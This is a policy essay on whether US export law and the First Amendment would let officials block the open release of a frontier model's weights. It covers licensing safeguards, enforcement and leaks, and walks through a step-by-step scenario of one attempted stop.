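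Opponents of a right to publish weights say these cases depended on people being able to read the code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, while people use source code to share ideas with each other. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on sending dangerous weights targets what the weights do, not what they express, and that courts have upheld similar limits even for source code.

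Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are made from human expression and are models of it, so they have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves. If a court agreed, the government would have to pass strict scrutiny, which means showing that it has a compelling reason for the restriction and that a narrower one would not work.

The argument about function seems stronger for the file of weights alone, because people don't read the numbers in it to learn the developer's opinion. But researchers do publish weights so that others can examine and test their work, which is closer to sharing a scientific result than to shipping a machine. The accompanying paper is plainly speech, and an order that also blocked the company from publishing it would be much harder to defend.

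A grave enough danger might justify restraining even speech. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. Officials could likewise win a court order against Heron 2 and then fail to keep the information secret.

### What a lawful licence would need

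In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible advice for Congress, because a system with those protections would be more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech. The protections would help developers even if the court decided that weights are not speech.

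The Supreme Court described the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The Court said the board had to decide quickly. To forbid a film, the board had to go to court itself and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. Judges also expect a licensing law to contain clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a license merely because they dislike the applicant.

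For weights, this would mean a published capability threshold, a deadline of perhaps two weeks, and written reasons for a refusal. The government, not the developer, would have to go to court. Anthropic's letter had none of these features. Lutnick gave no details of the danger, the order had no end date, and a company that disagreed would have had to sue.

Some of the proposals for a ceiling are hard to reconcile with those protections. Supporters of federal approval want the developer to prove that a model is safe, while *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government. The Commerce Secretary could also use the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act before a judge had heard the case. If a court decided that weights are speech, Congress might have to change both the burden of proof and the emergency powers.

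Secret evidence makes it harder for a court to review a decision quickly. If the government's case rests on a classified test of hacking skill, the company's lawyers may need security clearances before they can respond. A judge could read the results in private, but would then hear only the government's experts on whether a model that breaks into a simulated network eight times out of ten is dangerous.

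### Enforcing an order

An is-informed letter is quick to issue. BIS needs to notify only the company it wants to bind, and the regulations allow notice by telephone if a written version follows within two working days. Kessler said the letter to Anthropic did not go through the interdepartmental review that an ordinary licence application does. Officials who already had the evidence could probably act within a day.

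The courts can move quickly too. In the Pentagon Papers case, the government obtained a temporary restraining order two days after the first article appeared, and the Supreme Court gave its final ruling 15 days later. A company would have a harder time finding grounds to challenge an export order. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from the usual court review of federal agencies, so the company would probably have to argue that the department had acted outside its powers or violated the Constitution.

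A person who wilfully breaks the export law can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years for each violation. The maximum civil fine is about $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A free download has little obvious value, so a large company might pay very little in civil fines for one upload. Prosecutors could try to treat each foreign download as a separate violation, which would greatly increase the total.

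Those penalties should deter a company with offices and executives in the United States, but they would matter less to an employee who posted the weights anonymously. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. An order to the developer cannot prevent a leak, but officials could insist on tighter security while the order is in force.

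Once a model has been released, the government needs other companies' cooperation to stop copies from spreading. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since inspectors can trace a chip by its serial number but cannot trace software that way. Hugging Face would probably remove a file if BIS asked, but a Chinese hosting site would probably refuse, and file-sharing networks have no operator to ask.

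Officials would also have very little time. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng as saying that people share published weights "globally in minutes". This is a slight exaggeration for the largest models. Heron 2 has a trillion weights, which fill two terabytes if each takes two bytes. Downloading them over a one-gigabit connection would take about four and a half hours, so removing the page within an hour would interrupt many ordinary users. But a data centre with a connection a hundred times faster could download them in less than three minutes.

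A developer could also try to move abroad. After receiving a letter, it could not legally take the finished weights, because carrying them out of the country is also an export, but it could open a foreign laboratory and train the next model there. Perkins Coie reports that the 2025 rule would have controlled some closed models made abroad on American-controlled chips, but BIS has rescinded that rule. Moving would still be slow and expensive, though easier for a small team than for Meta, and the host country might have its own limits.

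### One attempted stop

Suppose officials try to stop the release of Heron 2 under the law as it stood in early December 2026. The company intends to publish the weights on 1 April.

1. On 9 March, CAISI finds that Heron 2 can break into a simulated company network in eight attempts out of ten. The attempt could fail before this, because the company does not have to submit the model and the voluntary scheme exempts open ones. Officials might first hear of Heron 2 on the day of the upload.
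2. CAISI sends the result to BIS on 12 March. There is no federal ceiling to compare it with, so the two bodies must decide for themselves whether eight out of ten is too many. If one official thinks the best Chinese open model is nearly as dangerous, the discussion could last past 1 April.
3. On 20 March the lawyers choose a legal basis. They could cite the provisions that Lutnick used in June, but they must explain why weights about to become public are not exempt under section 734.7. Changing the exclusion would give them a stronger case, but drafting the rule might take longer than the 12 days they have left.
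4. On 24 March an official telephones the company to ask for a delay. The company might agree, as OpenAI did when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 in June. It might also publish that evening, before anyone has told it that it needs a licence. BIS could avoid this risk by giving formal notice in the first call.
5. On 25 March BIS gives formal notice. The company could obey and apply for a licence, or it could upload the weights anyway and argue later that published material needs none. Its executives would be risking prison on an untested reading of the regulations, so most would obey.
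6. On 27 March the company asks a judge to suspend the order. The judge could decide that the department has exceeded its powers, or that the order is a prior restraint without adequate protections. If the judge suspends the order on 31 March and no higher court steps in overnight, the company can publish the next morning, and a government victory on appeal would come too late.
7. Suppose the judge leaves the order in place. An employee could still leak the weights, or a hacker could steal them. BIS could ask hosting companies to remove the copies, but it could not find them all.
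8. By July a Chinese company may have published a model that also succeeds eight times out of ten. The order would then protect very little, but it would stay in force until BIS withdrew it.

The order is most likely to work if the company is large, wants to stay on good terms with the government and has told officials about the model well before uploading it. A startup that gives no notice could publish a more dangerous model before BIS had started drafting a letter.
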